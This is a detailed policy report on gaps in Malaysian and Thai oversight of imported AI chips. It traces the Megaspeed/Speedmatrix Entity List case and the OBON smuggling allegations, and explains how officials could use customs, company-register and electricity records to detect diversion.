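Suppose a trading company imports 100 AI servers for a data centre in Johor. It files a customs declaration but needs no import licence (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). The company sells the servers to a tenant, who installs them without having to inform the secretariat. The tenant rents half of them to the subsidiary of a Chinese company. It does not disclose the subsidiary's name, because Malaysian rules do not require data centres to disclose their end users, Teoh reports. A year later the tenant sells 40 servers to a firm near Kuala Lumpur, and again the directive does not apply, because the servers have not left Malaysia.

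If someone imports 100 servers and then flies 20 of them to another country, the directive requires notice only of the export. A smuggler will not give that notice, and the secretariat has no record of the original 100 that would prompt it to look for the missing 20. MITI cannot tell from its files whether an operator has kept every server or secretly shipped out half of them, because the operator submits no form in either case.

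The *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* (2010) places its sections on registers in the part on permits and broker registration. The Act was not written to keep a national inventory, and there would be no reason to include a server in such a register if it never needs a permit.

On 12 November 2026, reporters asked Johari about a company suspected of channelling chips to Chinese users. He said he could not see what law the government would use to investigate the company if it had bought the chips for its own use in data centres. AsiaOne reports that he had no plans to open an inquiry. His answer is consistent with the Act, which does not treat renting out computing power as an export. Under the American rule that took effect a week later, such a rental could need a licence.

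Nvidia partly fills the gap through its contracts. According to Teoh, they require its cloud partners in Malaysia to supply some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49 per cent of their services. Nvidia may therefore know more about some users of Malaysian data centres than the Malaysian government does. Industry sources told Teoh that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. This share is not directly comparable with Nvidia's limit, because some operators are not Nvidia partners and much of the capacity may run ordinary computers.

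### Why customs could not supply a list

Every customs declaration includes the importer's name, so the customs database probably already contains the names of many AI chip importers, but they are hard to distinguish from importers of ordinary computers. The News International describes the records of Malaysian regulators and customs officials as incomplete, which fits this account better than a complete absence of records.

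Customs services around the world share a set of six-digit tariff codes. A server with eight H100s usually falls under 8471.50, the code for computer processing units, and so does a server that runs a hotel's booking system. Loose accelerator boards may come in under 8473.30, for computer parts, and bare chips under 8542.31, for processors. None of these codes depends on a chip's total processing performance (TPP).

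A country can add its own digits to tariff codes to make finer categories. Malaysia notified the World Trade Organization of its export control in July 2026, and the entry (WTO, 2026) has "00" where the tariff code should be. A customs officer looking for AI chips would therefore have to search product descriptions, which vary between importers and may be false.

An analyst could also search import records by price. The 30 servers that customs intercepted in October were worth about RM1.7 million each, and 72 that it intercepted in June about RM735,000 each. Few ordinary servers cost that much. Extracting every import under tariff code 8471.50 declared at more than RM500,000 a unit would quickly produce a first list of importers to question.

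Such a list would be incomplete. Importers can understate the value of goods as easily as they can misdescribe them. Computers enter Malaysia duty-free under a WTO agreement on information technology, so customs loses no revenue when an importer picks the wrong tariff code among those for computers, and it has had little reason to check. Goods that stay in a free zone, which Malaysian law treats as outside the country for customs duty, might not go through an ordinary import declaration.

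MITI said on 13 November that it was checking with customs whether chips brought into Malaysia had left again. *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) reports that the deputy minister, Sim Tze Tzin, described this to parliament on 19 November as a review under domestic law. The review has to establish which chips entered the country before it can identify those that left. It also has to deal separately with exports that predate the directive of 14 July 2025. By 1 December the ministry was still asking the US government for names.

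A list from Washington would probably help most with imports under the November rule. BIS has less information on earlier shipments, because a server assembled in Taiwan and flown directly to Kuala Lumpur leaves no export filing in the United States. Nvidia knows which server builders and distributors it sold to, but its records may not include a Malaysian firm that bought through a chain of resellers.

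Knowing the importers' names would not establish who uses the chips either. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that Johari said the authorities lack proper records on chip customers, who could include companies that have never imported anything.

### Which agency knows what

The information Malaysia does have is spread across several agencies. MITI's *Malaysia* (2019), a presentation on sharing information between agencies, lists the police, customs, the maritime enforcement agency and the communications commission as enforcers of the Act. A Strategic Trade Action Committee brings the partner ministries together. Malaysia had a way to coordinate export control well before the data-centre boom, but the agencies that deal with data centres have different jobs.

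The Malaysian Investment Development Authority (MIDA) has records of data-centre operators and tenants. MITI used them after BIS blacklisted seven companies in November and listed three of them under Malaysia. It checked the records and replied that one of the three was neither a data-centre operator nor a tenant in Malaysia (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). Such records are valuable because officials can look up a company that somebody else has named, and some governments may not have them. But the records don't show which tenants have AI chips or who rents those chips.

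| Body | Role | What its records can show |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic Trade Secretariat (MITI) | Assesses chip forms and handles permits | Declared exports, transit and transhipment |
| Customs | Processes declarations and intercepts shipments | Importer, description, value and tariff code |
| MIDA | Handles investment and passes government notices to operators | Data-centre operators and tenants |
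| Data Centre Task Force | Approves projects; the Digital Ministry reports its totals | Approved projects and planned investment |
| Companies Commission | Registers companies | Shareholders and parent companies named in filings |

Combining these records would be useful even without a new law. If customs records showed expensive servers going to an address where MIDA had no tenant on record, officials would have a reason to visit, though they would also need the right to enter. The Act lets the Controller appoint additional enforcement officers, so MITI could in principle choose people who understand data centres, but they would still be enforcing a law about exports.

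MITI describes verification visits to data centres as part of its "regular monitoring" of the sector. Teoh reports that the ministry stressed in November that a visit does not clear a company of wrongdoing. That caution is sensible because officials have no list of servers to check against and operators have no duty to name their users.

MIDA also has to pass on instructions whose legal force is unclear. After the November blacklisting, MITI had MIDA tell operators not to host, lease space to or provide services to the seven companies. Tan calls this advice, while The News International calls it an order. An operator that ignored the notice would risk trouble with the United States, but it is not clear which provision of the Strategic Trade Act it would have broken. Malaysiakini reports that on 18 November Johari was still asking American officials to clarify the licensing requirements, including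 how these applied to services for third parties.

### Seizures and other enforcement

Customs has had some success in stopping smuggling through the main airport. On 5 June 2026, officers inspecting the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur International Airport found 72 servers with AI chips, worth RM52.9 million. They were declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). On 15 October, officers found 30 more servers in the same zone, declared as electric components. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that customs linked the October shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including the June shipment.

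Both cases show that Malaysian officers can find falsely described AI servers, and that the directive gives them a rule to enforce. The October servers were in transit through Malaysia from another Asian country to a third country. The directive covers transit, but these servers were not leaving a Malaysian data centre, so the seizures provide little evidence about whether customs could catch a tenant removing servers from a rack in Johor.

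The two seizures came to 102 servers. If each held eight chips, that makes 816 chips. Nobody knows how many others got through.

In each case customs called in a Malaysian company to assist the investigation, but neither report mentions a charge. A lack of trials would not by itself prove a lack of enforcement, because offenders can settle some cases by paying a penalty. MITI's *STA2010 Regulatory Updates* (2022) explains that a 2017 amendment allowed the minister to make regulations for such settlements with the public prosecutor's approval, and the regulations followed in 2022. The number of permits granted and refused and the number of officers who assess the forms would better show how the directive works, but neither MITI's guideline nor the WTO entry for the measure gives these figures.

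Malaysia also looked into reports in 2025 that a Chinese company in the country was using servers with Nvidia chips to develop AI. Malaysia found no evidence of illicit trade, according to The Straits Times. This finding offers limited reassurance, because using a server in Malaysia is not trade under the Act, even if the user's nationality might concern BIS.

### The scale of building

Investment in data centres has outgrown the arrangements for overseeing them. Teoh puts it at RM1.25 billion in 2021 and RM95.8 billion in the first half of 2026, about 77 times as much in half the time. CNA reported in November that total investment since 2021 had reached nearly US$100 billion, when 55 of the 117 approved projects were operating.

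Malaysian agencies evidently count different things when they measure this growth. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) cites a MIDA figure of RM123.5 billion across 86 data-centre and cloud projects in the first nine months of 2026. The Data Centre Task Force, set up by the government in February 2025, had approved 27 projects worth RM225.97 billion by October, according to The Star's *27 data centre projects worth RM225.97bil approved under task force* (2026). The average is about RM1.4 billion a project for MIDA and RM8.4 billion for the task force. A company that deals with both bodies could appear in both totals.

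The electricity figures differ even more. The Star's *12.3GW energy capacity approved for data centres as of August, Parliament told* (2026) gives both approved supply and forecast demand.

| Electricity measure | Megawatts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity, November 2026 | 1,400 | Teoh |
| Forecast maximum demand, 2030 | 8,390 | The Star |
| Supply approved by August 2026 | 12,300 | The Star |
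| Combined maximum demand of all 117 projects | about 23,500 | Mustaffa |

The largest figure is almost 17 times the smallest, partly because many projects are unfinished and some may never open. A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project told Mustaffa that operators may lock in the price of electricity by reserving far more than they need. He expects up to half of the capacity signed for in Southeast Asia to disappear because of the new American rules.

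None of these figures is a count of the AI chips in Malaysia. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so 1,400 megawatts could power 140,000 servers, or 1.12 million chips, if no power went to cooling or other computers. The true number must be well below that, but electricity capacity alone is not enough to determine how far below.

### The proposed monitoring law

On 12 November 2026, Johari gave some details of the monitoring law under consideration. AsiaOne reports that companies planning to build data centres would have to disclose who will operate the site, where it is and how many graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common type of AI chip) they will bring in. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*, citing the newspaper Malay Mail, adds that operators would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use.

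This would give Malaysia its first official figures for the number of chips at each site. Their usefulness would depend on when operators report and whether they have to update their declarations. A company that applies in 2027 to build a hall for 10,000 GPUs may open it in 2029 with 6,000 of a newer model, which would make the figure in the application useless to an inspector. It would be much more useful if operators had to declare chips by serial number within days of each delivery and report any removals. The 55 sites already operating would also need to make an initial declaration, but the plan as AsiaOne describes it is aimed at new applicants.

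The planned disclosures also omit who owns the operator and who its cloud customers are. An operator could report every chip accurately and still rent all of them to a Chinese company without disclosing it. The law would therefore make smuggling harder to hide but would do little to reveal remote access. Requiring operators to identify large customers would address this, but operators would object to handing over their customer lists, and the government would need staff able to check them.

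Electricity use is an easy but weak check on whether reported chips are present. A site with 1,000 eight-chip H100 servers draws about 10 megawatts at full load, before cooling. If the operator secretly ships out 200 servers and runs the rest at full load, the site draws about 8 megawatts, the same as if all the servers were there but customers were using them less heavily than usual. Tom's Hardware raises this problem and argues that the lack of physical audits could undermine the scheme. The method would work better for finding large discrepancies, such as when an operator has declared 8,000 chips at a site that uses only enough electricity for lighting.

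The government also intends to make operators pay for electricity capacity they reserve but do not use. The Star's *Data centres must pay for unused power allocations, says Johari* (2026) describes this as a way to stop companies tying up supply. The charge could also help verification, because operators would have less reason to inflate the electricity figures that officials would compare with their chip declarations.

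On 19 October, before Johari's announcement, the Ministry of Economy said that a related bill, the Digital Infrastructure (Data Center) Bill, should go to cabinet in 2027. Xinhua's *Malaysia unveils circular economy framework, moves to regulate data centers* (2026) lists the bill's purposes as addressing energy and water concerns and ensuring that investment benefits the domestic digital economy, but does not list export control. Ministers could add the chip disclosures to this bill, which might be quicker than starting a separate one, or amend the Strategic Trade Act to cover imports.

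Whichever they choose, a bill that reaches cabinet in 2027 must still pass parliament and is unlikely to be in force by 17 February, when existing data centres above the American threshold are due to have licences. But current data centre capacity is only about a sixth of the demand forecast for 2030, so a register started in 2027 could still record most of Malaysia's future AI chips as they arrived.

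## Megaspeed: tracing one company's ownership, chips and customers

Megaspeed International is a Singapore-based cloud company that rents access to Nvidia chips. Its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, needs no permit to bring in its own servers and install them in halls that other companies own, so Malaysia's permit system misses tenants like it. American investigators have been looking into Megaspeed since 2024, and BIS added it to the Entity List in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), a blog post on the listing, found no report of criminal charges against the company.

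MITI, BIS, Nvidia and at least one landlord have all dealt with Megaspeed or Speedmatrix, and each could see a different part of the business.

### Purchases, leases and investigations

The Department of Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion. A joint statement of 16 November 2026 by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) describes what followed. In May 2025, Commerce investigators requested Nvidia's sales records for chips that had reached Megaspeed directly or through other firms. A month later, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed's premises with Singaporean law enforcement officers and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in the criminal investigation.

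The investigators had to ask about indirect sales because Nvidia sells chips to server builders. Nvidia's records might show only a sale to a manufacturer in Taiwan, and the investigators would then have to ask that manufacturer how many servers went to Megaspeed.

In October 2025 Senator Tom Cotton asked the Commerce Department to investigate Megaspeed, including any "suspicious ownership, affiliations, or ties to U.S chip companies". His press release, published by swark.today as *Senator Cotton Requests Investigation into Megaspeed for Skirting U.S. Export Laws* (2025), alleged that Megaspeed had recently received billions of dollars' worth of American chips and was a spin-off of 7Road, which it described as a cloud company owned by the Chinese government.

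There is firmer evidence that chips reached Malaysia, but no public figure for how many. *Malaysia checks AI chip re-exports, denies clearing Megaspeed* (Tan, 2026) reports MITI's confirmation on 13 November 2026 that Speedmatrix brings its own servers and AI chips into the country. The ministry did not give quantities or dates.

Press reports name two landlords for Speedmatrix. *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips on behalf of Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, at a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian conglomerate YTL. *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (Malaysiakini, 2026) cites anonymous sources who told Bloomberg that Speedmatrix leased 18 megawatts from DayOne, a Singapore-based data-centre operator.

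If that figure is right, the DayOne space could run at most about 1,800 eight-chip H100 servers, or 14,400 chips, even if none of its 18 megawatts went to cooling. That is about 19 times the number of chips needed to cross the American threshold for data centres. The servers would be worth about RM3.1 billion, or US$750 million, at RM1.7 million each, the approximate value of those that Malaysian customs intercepted in October. Purchases of even US$2 billion would therefore fill nearly three such leases. A group with companies in several countries could have that much space, but nobody could check the senator's figure by visiting one hall.

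Alibaba's reported use of the chips may not have broken American rules at the time, though BIS and industry lawyers disagree about what the law was before November 2026.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says it operates lawfully and complies with American export controls, according to the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞's *美列7家實體清單、3家在馬來西亞，馬方只認2家* (2026). It has also said nobody has supported the press reports with verifiable evidence, and Bot Mutiny reports that the company hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation. A story linked from The Star's *Miti says it has never cleared Megaspeed or subsidiary Speedmatrix* (2026) reports that the company said it had cooperated with US inspections.

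Alibaba has issued a narrower denial, saying that BIS was wrong to list its Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, and that Apex never diverted restricted chips to unauthorised destinations. This would answer an accusation of smuggling, but it does not address whether Alibaba used chips that stayed in Johor.

### The seven companies on the official notice

BIS filed the Entity List notice on 23 November 2026, effective the same day, and the Federal Register published it on 25 November. *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, gives the names and addresses. The third column below is based on Malaysian and press accounts where they exist, and otherwise on the company type in the name ("Sdn Bhd" is Malaysian, "Pte Ltd" Singaporean and "PT" Indonesian).

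| Company | Country heading in the notice | Place of registration | Addresses in the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSFusion Sdn Bhd | Malaysia | Malaysia | Four, in Johor and Kuala Lumpur |
| PT Megaspeed International | Malaysia | Indonesia | Three, in Johor and Selangor |
| Speedmatrix Sdn Bhd | Malaysia | Malaysia | The same three |
| Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore) | Singapore | Singapore | Bras Basah Road |
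| Megaspeed International Pte Ltd | Singapore | Singapore | Beach Road and Collyer Quay |
| Swiftdata Pte Ltd | Singapore | Singapore | Sin Ming Lane and Venture Drive |
| Megaspeed (Thailand) Co Ltd | Thailand | Thailand | Pathum Wan, Bangkok |

Press confusion is mostly about PT Megaspeed International, which BIS listed under Malaysia although MITI does not accept it as Malaysian. Tan explains that it is an Indonesian subsidiary of the Singapore company. BIS and MITI can both be right, because the Entity List groups companies by the addresses BIS has for them, and a company registered in Jakarta can have an office in Johor.

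MITI's answer doesn't explain where BIS got three Malaysian addresses for PT Megaspeed, an Indonesian company. One possible source is shipping papers that named the company as the recipient. Malaysian customs could check this by searching its import declarations for PT Megaspeed at those addresses.

Two other press descriptions need correcting. Malaysiakini calls Speedmatrix a company registered in Singapore, but Tan cites Malaysian company filings that name Megaspeed as its parent, and MITI accepts Speedmatrix as Malaysian. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) refers to Megaspeed and "six related firms", but the notice gives no shareholdings and does not establish that all seven are related. Apex belongs to a different group, as Telecompaper's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary in chip crackdown* also reports.

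PT Megaspeed and Speedmatrix have the same three addresses, one of which is unit B0342 at Eko Galleria, a commercial complex in Johor. MSFusion has an address at B0341 in the same block. Neighbouring offices are a good reason to ask whether two companies have the same directors or staff, but they are weak evidence of common ownership, since an accountant or company secretary may run many clients' registered offices from one corridor.

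BIS can list a company without proving diversion. A committee of officials from several departments decides by majority vote, and it needs reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that the company has acted against American interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. The stated ground for listing Megaspeed is a "significant risk" of diversion, and 日本時事新聞 points out that the notice describes no particular shipment or recipient. The listing was still unusual because it was the first BIS rule of 2026 to add anyone to the Entity List, after two in August that only removed a company or addresses.

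The licence requirement for Megaspeed covers everything subject to American export rules, including ordinary network switches, and BIS will presume that it should refuse applications. That scope is broader than the bar on American-made semiconductors that Revell (2026) describes in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*.

However, the listing covers only the seven named companies, because BIS has suspended the rule that would extend it to companies they own. If Megaspeed registered a new Malaysian subsidiary, the listing would not cover it. If the suspension ends in January, the restrictions would also apply to the seven companies' majority-owned subsidiaries, and MIDA's notice to data centres, which names only the seven, would be incomplete. MIDA could add the subsidiaries only if somebody had traced the group's shareholdings.

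### From a company name to its owners

Tracing ownership starts with a company's exact legal name and registration number, because a trading name such as "Megaspeed" can cover several companies, and a company keeps its number when it changes its name. The Companies Commission of Malaysia sells company profiles to anyone for a small fee. Speedmatrix's filings there lead to its parent in Singapore.

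An official who stopped there would probably have felt reassured, because Singapore is not under an American arms embargo and a Singaporean parent company sounds harmless. The next search, in Singapore's company register, is the important one. That register also sells company profiles to the public, which list direct shareholders, directors and former names.

BIS lists "7Road International" as an alias of both the Singapore and the Thai company. If that was once Megaspeed's registered name, the register should show when it changed. The alias is consistent with Cotton's allegation of a spin-off, but it does not show who owns Megaspeed now, since a company can keep an old name on contracts and bank accounts long after a sale.

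The next step is to date every change of owner and compare those dates with the chip orders. Since November 2023, a buyer with a Chinese parent has needed an American licence for advanced chips. Suppose a Chinese parent sold a cloud company in March, and the company received 500 servers in February and 500 in April. The February delivery would have needed a licence because of the parent, but the April delivery might not have. To judge whether the sale was real, an investigator would also want to know what the buyer paid, who lent the money, and whether the seller kept an option to buy the shares back, none of which is recorded in a share register.

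The shareholder may be another company, registered in a place with different disclosure rules. Hong Kong's public register shows who a company's shareholders are. The British Virgin Islands does not publish shareholder lists, so an investigator has to ask the authorities there, usually through police or financial-crime channels that generally require a suspected offence. A Malaysian official who wanted to know only whether a tenant had a Chinese parent would struggle to name an offence, and so to get the records, because neither the ownership nor the renting breaks Malaysian strategic trade law.

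A nominee shareholder appears in the register but holds the shares for someone else under a private agreement. This is legal and often innocent. For example, a law firm may hold shares for a client during a merger. Since June 2025 Singapore has required companies to tell its registry about nominees and the people behind them, but the public can see only that a shareholder is a nominee. Typical signs of an undeclared nominee are having no visible means of paying for the shares and holding shares in dozens of unrelated companies.

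Beneficial-ownership registers are meant to identify the people behind nominees and holding companies by making each company declare who ultimately owns or controls it. Malaysia has required such declarations under its amended companies law since April 2024, with a threshold of 20 per cent of the shares or votes. Singapore set up a central register in 2020 with a threshold of more than 25 per cent. Hong Kong uses the same threshold as Singapore, but each company keeps its own register. All three also require companies to declare people who control them by other means, and none opens the full information to the general public. A Malaysian enforcement agency can use the Malaysian register, but it would have to ask the Singaporean authorities what Megaspeed had declared there.

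The thresholds leave room for evasion. If four people each own exactly 25 per cent of a company, none of them exceeds Singapore's shareholding threshold. The result also depends on how indirect stakes are counted. Suppose a company in Shenzhen owns 60 per cent of a Hong Kong company, which owns 40 per cent of a Singapore cloud provider. Multiplying the two stakes gives the Shenzhen company a 24 per cent economic interest in the provider. But its majority stake in the Hong Kong company lets it decide how all the votes from the 40 per cent stake are cast, which may be enough to control the provider if the other shareholders are small and scattered.

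The registers also rely on companies' own declarations. Someone who hides behind a nominee is unlikely to report it, and a registry clerk has little to check the declaration against.

A company can control another while owning few or none of its shares. It might lend the money for the servers, appoint the directors, or buy nearly all the computing capacity under a long contract that it can cancel at short notice. Public records may show some of these arrangements. Malaysia and Singapore both require companies to register charges, which give a lender a claim on their assets, so the register may show who financed servers that secure a loan. Audited accounts may disclose dealings with related companies and dependence on one customer.

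BIS now expects data centres and exporters to check for direct and indirect control as well as ownership. If Alibaba did account for most of Speedmatrix's work, that alone would not make Alibaba its parent or make Speedmatrix a Chinese-headquartered company under the American test, but it would be a strong reason to investigate further.

### What a Malaysian official could have looked up

Much of the basic information was available, cheaply, well before the Entity List notice.

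| When | Where | What a search could show |
|---|---|---|
| Once Speedmatrix had filed its shareholders | Companies Commission of Malaysia | Megaspeed International as parent |
| The same day | Singapore's company register | Megaspeed's direct shareholders, directors and former names |
| After April 2024, with authorisation | Malaysia's beneficial-ownership register | The people Speedmatrix declared as its owners |
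| After each import | Customs declarations | The named importer, goods and declared value |
| From October 2025 | Senator Cotton's press release | The alleged link to 7Road |
| From 23 November 2026 | The BIS notice | Shared addresses and aliases |

Anyone with a credit card could do the first two searches in perhaps an hour. An official who first heard of Megaspeed in October 2025 would still have had 13 months to do them before BIS acted. The fuller version of MITI's 13 November statement, carried in AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026), mentions site visits and a review of re-exports but no inquiry into ownership.

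The customs search would have been more useful for Speedmatrix than for the country as a whole. Tariff codes are little help in finding every importer of AI servers, but an ordinary database query can find every import by one named company. It would still miss servers that a trading company imported and then sold to Speedmatrix.

An official with those import figures could have compared them with the leases. Suppose a tenant has imported 4,000 H100 servers and leases a total of 18 megawatts. That is enough power to run at most 1,800 of them at full load, so the official should ask about the other 2,200. They might be in boxes awaiting a new hall, installed but idle, sold to another Malaysian company, or out of the country. The comparison gives the official a specific question to ask without anybody entering a data centre, though it doesn't prove smuggling.

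### The site visits

MITI officers visited data centres that Speedmatrix occupied, but the ministry says such routine visits do not clear a company. It gave no dates, chip count or findings. It also warned companies not to misrepresent their dealings with government agencies, which suggests it thought someone had presented a visit as an approval, although it did not say who.

MITI could inspect Speedmatrix's premises and still say that it had never cleared the company, because Malaysia had no procedure for clearing a tenant. Speedmatrix did not need an import permit or have to declare its users, so MITI had no application to approve and its officers had no declaration to check. MITI's permit powers would have applied only if Speedmatrix had sent chips out of the country. The visits could confirm that the tenant existed and had servers in the building, which is useful to an investment ministry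 but of little use for export control.

According to AsiaOne, the ministry says Malaysia does not enforce export controls that other countries impose unilaterally, although it expects companies to take them into account. An officer on a routine visit in 2025 would therefore have had little reason under Malaysian law to ask whether Alibaba was using the servers.

BIS had a clearer purpose in June 2025, when its agents carried out an "end-use check" in person and could compare what they saw with the sales records requested from Nvidia a month earlier. But the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice say only that the check took place "at Megaspeed", without specifying an office or a data centre, and they report no count or conclusion. Singaporean officers have no authority in Johor, so if the visit was to Megaspeed's Singapore premises, the agents may have seen contracts and accounts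 but none of the Malaysian servers. MITI's officers were near the racks but did not have the sales records.

The move to a criminal investigation shows that the American authorities still had questions after the visit, but not that chips were missing.

Nvidia is better placed than either government to count its own products. It can match serial numbers against its sales, and its software can make each working chip report its identity, which a non-working replica could not do. But Nvidia has a commercial interest in finding no problem with a large customer, so a regulator would want the underlying list as well as Nvidia's conclusion. The firmest evidence of Nvidia's judgement in this case is the "no sell" listing, which stopped Nvidia's own sales but could not by itself recover chips already delivered or stop a reseller from selling old stock.

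### A correct count and an unknown user

If inspectors had found all 14,400 chips that the DayOne lease could power, each genuine and in its declared place, that would have been strong evidence against smuggling from that hall. But the count would not have shown whether the chips were serving a Malaysian bank, a Singaporean laboratory or Alibaba, because customers can use chips remotely without moving them.

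To identify the user, an inspector would start with the contract and invoices, which give the customer's legal name. That name may reveal little. "Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore)" does not mention Alibaba, and BIS's notice lists no parent company for it, so someone scanning a customer list for well-known Chinese companies would miss it. Each large customer therefore needs the same ownership search as the operator.

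Payment records can show whether another company pays the bills. Login records can show where connections come from, but a Chinese engineer may connect through an office or gateway in Singapore, and a Singaporean engineer may be travelling in China. The files on the servers would be better evidence of who is training what, but they are also the most confidential data in the building, and even the cloud operator may be unable to read them if the customer has encrypted them.

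The arrangement reported at the YTL site would probably have been among the easier ones to check. If Speedmatrix ran a block of chips for one large customer, a single contract might have named that customer or its subsidiary. An officer would have needed the right to demand the contract, or enough curiosity to ask for it, and a company register to look up the name, but no advanced monitoring technology. This partly supports the view that capacity is the obstacle, because the legal power was missing. But such a power takes few resources to provide, and its absence is hard to blame on a shortage of specialists.

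### The landlords' response and the promised audit

DayOne began contacting its lenders on 24 November, the day after the listing, and told them it was ending its relationship with Speedmatrix. Malaysiakini reports that DayOne also hopes to sell shares in the United States, which gives it a strong reason to avoid a tenant on an American blacklist.

Landlords can thus act much faster than a legislature, but an eviction may make verification harder because Speedmatrix would have to move or sell its servers. A sale within Malaysia would now normally need an American licence, and an export would need a Malaysian permit as well. If Speedmatrix found another landlord willing to ignore MIDA's advice, it could probably move its own servers there and keep the same customers without either document, and MITI would not automatically be notified. The best time to record the servers' serial numbers is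 therefore before the tenant starts disconnecting them.

Megaspeed has promised a count of its own. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*, published on 13 November, reports that the company announced an inventory audit to account for all its restricted GPUs. A convincing audit would start from the suppliers' sales records, because a company that wanted to hide a diversion could leave the missing chips off its own purchase list. It would then balance the figures:

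*chips received = chips on site + chips in transit or repair + chips sold or returned + chips scrapped + chips missing*

If suppliers delivered 10,000 chips and auditors found 9,200 in racks, 300 in repair and 400 with documented buyers, 100 would be missing. The auditors would also need to verify the 400 sales, since a false invoice is an easy way to hide a diversion. They would have to count every site at the same time, or seal each one after counting it. Otherwise the group could move a server counted in Johor on Monday to Indonesia and have it counted again on Friday.

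Even if the auditors accounted for every chip, they could not settle the reports of work for Alibaba without also examining customer contracts. They would also need to visit the DayOne hall before Speedmatrix moves out.

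## Thailand and Indonesia: promoting AI investment and policing it

Thailand already faced a larger case when BIS put Megaspeed (Thailand) on the Entity List. In May, Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) reported that the United States suspected OBON, a Bangkok company with links to the national AI programme, of helping to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers to China. If the allegations are true, many of OBON's servers only passed through Thailand, whereas press reports about Johor describe chips that stayed there and served a Chinese user remotely.

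### The allegations against OBON

The case rests on an indictment made public in March 2026 and summarised in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. A co-founder of the server builder Super Micro and two other men allegedly arranged for a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. The servers, many of them assembled in the United States, went to Super Micro's premises in Taiwan and then to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

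Prosecutors put Company-1's purchases in 2024 and 2025 at about $2.5 billion. They say at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. All three defendants have pleaded not guilty, according to Bloomberg.

The indictment names neither OBON nor Alibaba. Bloomberg got both names from unnamed people familiar with the matter, and reported in May that American authorities had not publicly accused either company. Mako's essay in Fulcrum therefore overstates the official position when it says the authorities "publicly flagged" OBON. Alibaba denies any business relationship with OBON or Super Micro. Bloomberg found no public reply from OBON. The company's listed telephone number no longer worked, nobody answered an email, and building staff turned a reporter away from its official address.

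The Next Web's *The Thai end of the Supermicro chip-smuggling case has a name* (2026) describes OBON as a public partner of Thailand's National AI Strategy. According to Bloomberg, OBON created Siam AI, the country's "sovereign cloud" champion and its first official Nvidia cloud partner. Ratanaphon Wongnapachant, a nephew of the former prime minister Thaksin Shinawatra, has been chief executive of both companies. He says that he left OBON when he launched Siam AI and that Siam AI has nothing to do with the smuggling case. A Thai government spokesperson declined to comment.

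Thai officials could have noticed OBON's imports without help from Washington, since Thai customs presumably had the same information as Bloomberg, and earlier. Bloomberg tracked the imports through a commercial database, Big Trade Data, under the tariff code that covers AI servers. Imports fell steeply around October 2024, when Super Micro audited the customer and paused shipments. They climbed again in April and May 2025, just before the Diffusion Rule would have required permits for shipments to Thailand.

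The size of the purchases was itself a reason for suspicion. Malaysia's October seizure implies a value of about US$410,000 a server, at which $2.5 billion would buy some 6,100 servers. Running them all would take about 61 megawatts before cooling. If each server had cost twice as much, there would be half as many, but they would still need about 30 megawatts. The Bangkok data centre that OBON announced in 2024 was small. An official who compared the import figures with its electricity bill would have had good reason to ask where the rest of the servers were.

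Super Micro's own compliance staff responded to much less, with nearly $100 million of sales to Company-1 in a single quarter prompting the October 2024 audit.

### A Thai export law that starts with nuclear goods

Even if every allegation is true, it is not clear that sending the servers to China broke Thailand's strategic trade law, the Trade Control on Weapons of Mass Destruction Related Items Act of 2019. According to Baker McKenzie's note *Thailand*, the Act came into force on 1 January 2020, with the Ministry of Commerce as the main supervising authority. The ministry's Department of Foreign Trade runs the licensing.

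Mentes's slide presentation to exporters, *Thailand’s Strategic Trade Control Regulatory Updates* (2025), lists the Act's tools as licensing, self-certification, a compulsory check on end uses and end users, and voluntary compliance programmes. The compulsory check is a catch-all control that applies when there is reasonable doubt about a link to weapons of mass destruction. VATupdate's *Notification published on export control enforcement measures for dual-use items* (2021) gives its starting date as 26 December 2021. The control has the same weakness as section 12 of the Malaysian Act, although Malaysia at least issued a directive naming AI chips.

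Licensing took much longer. The Nation's *Thailand to introduce licensing measures for dual use items* (2024) reported in July 2024 that Thailand had yet to enforce it. The ministry then planned to begin in January 2026, according to Mondaq, but began on 30 July 2026, more than six and a half years after the Act came into force. All the purchases in the indictment were made before licensing began.

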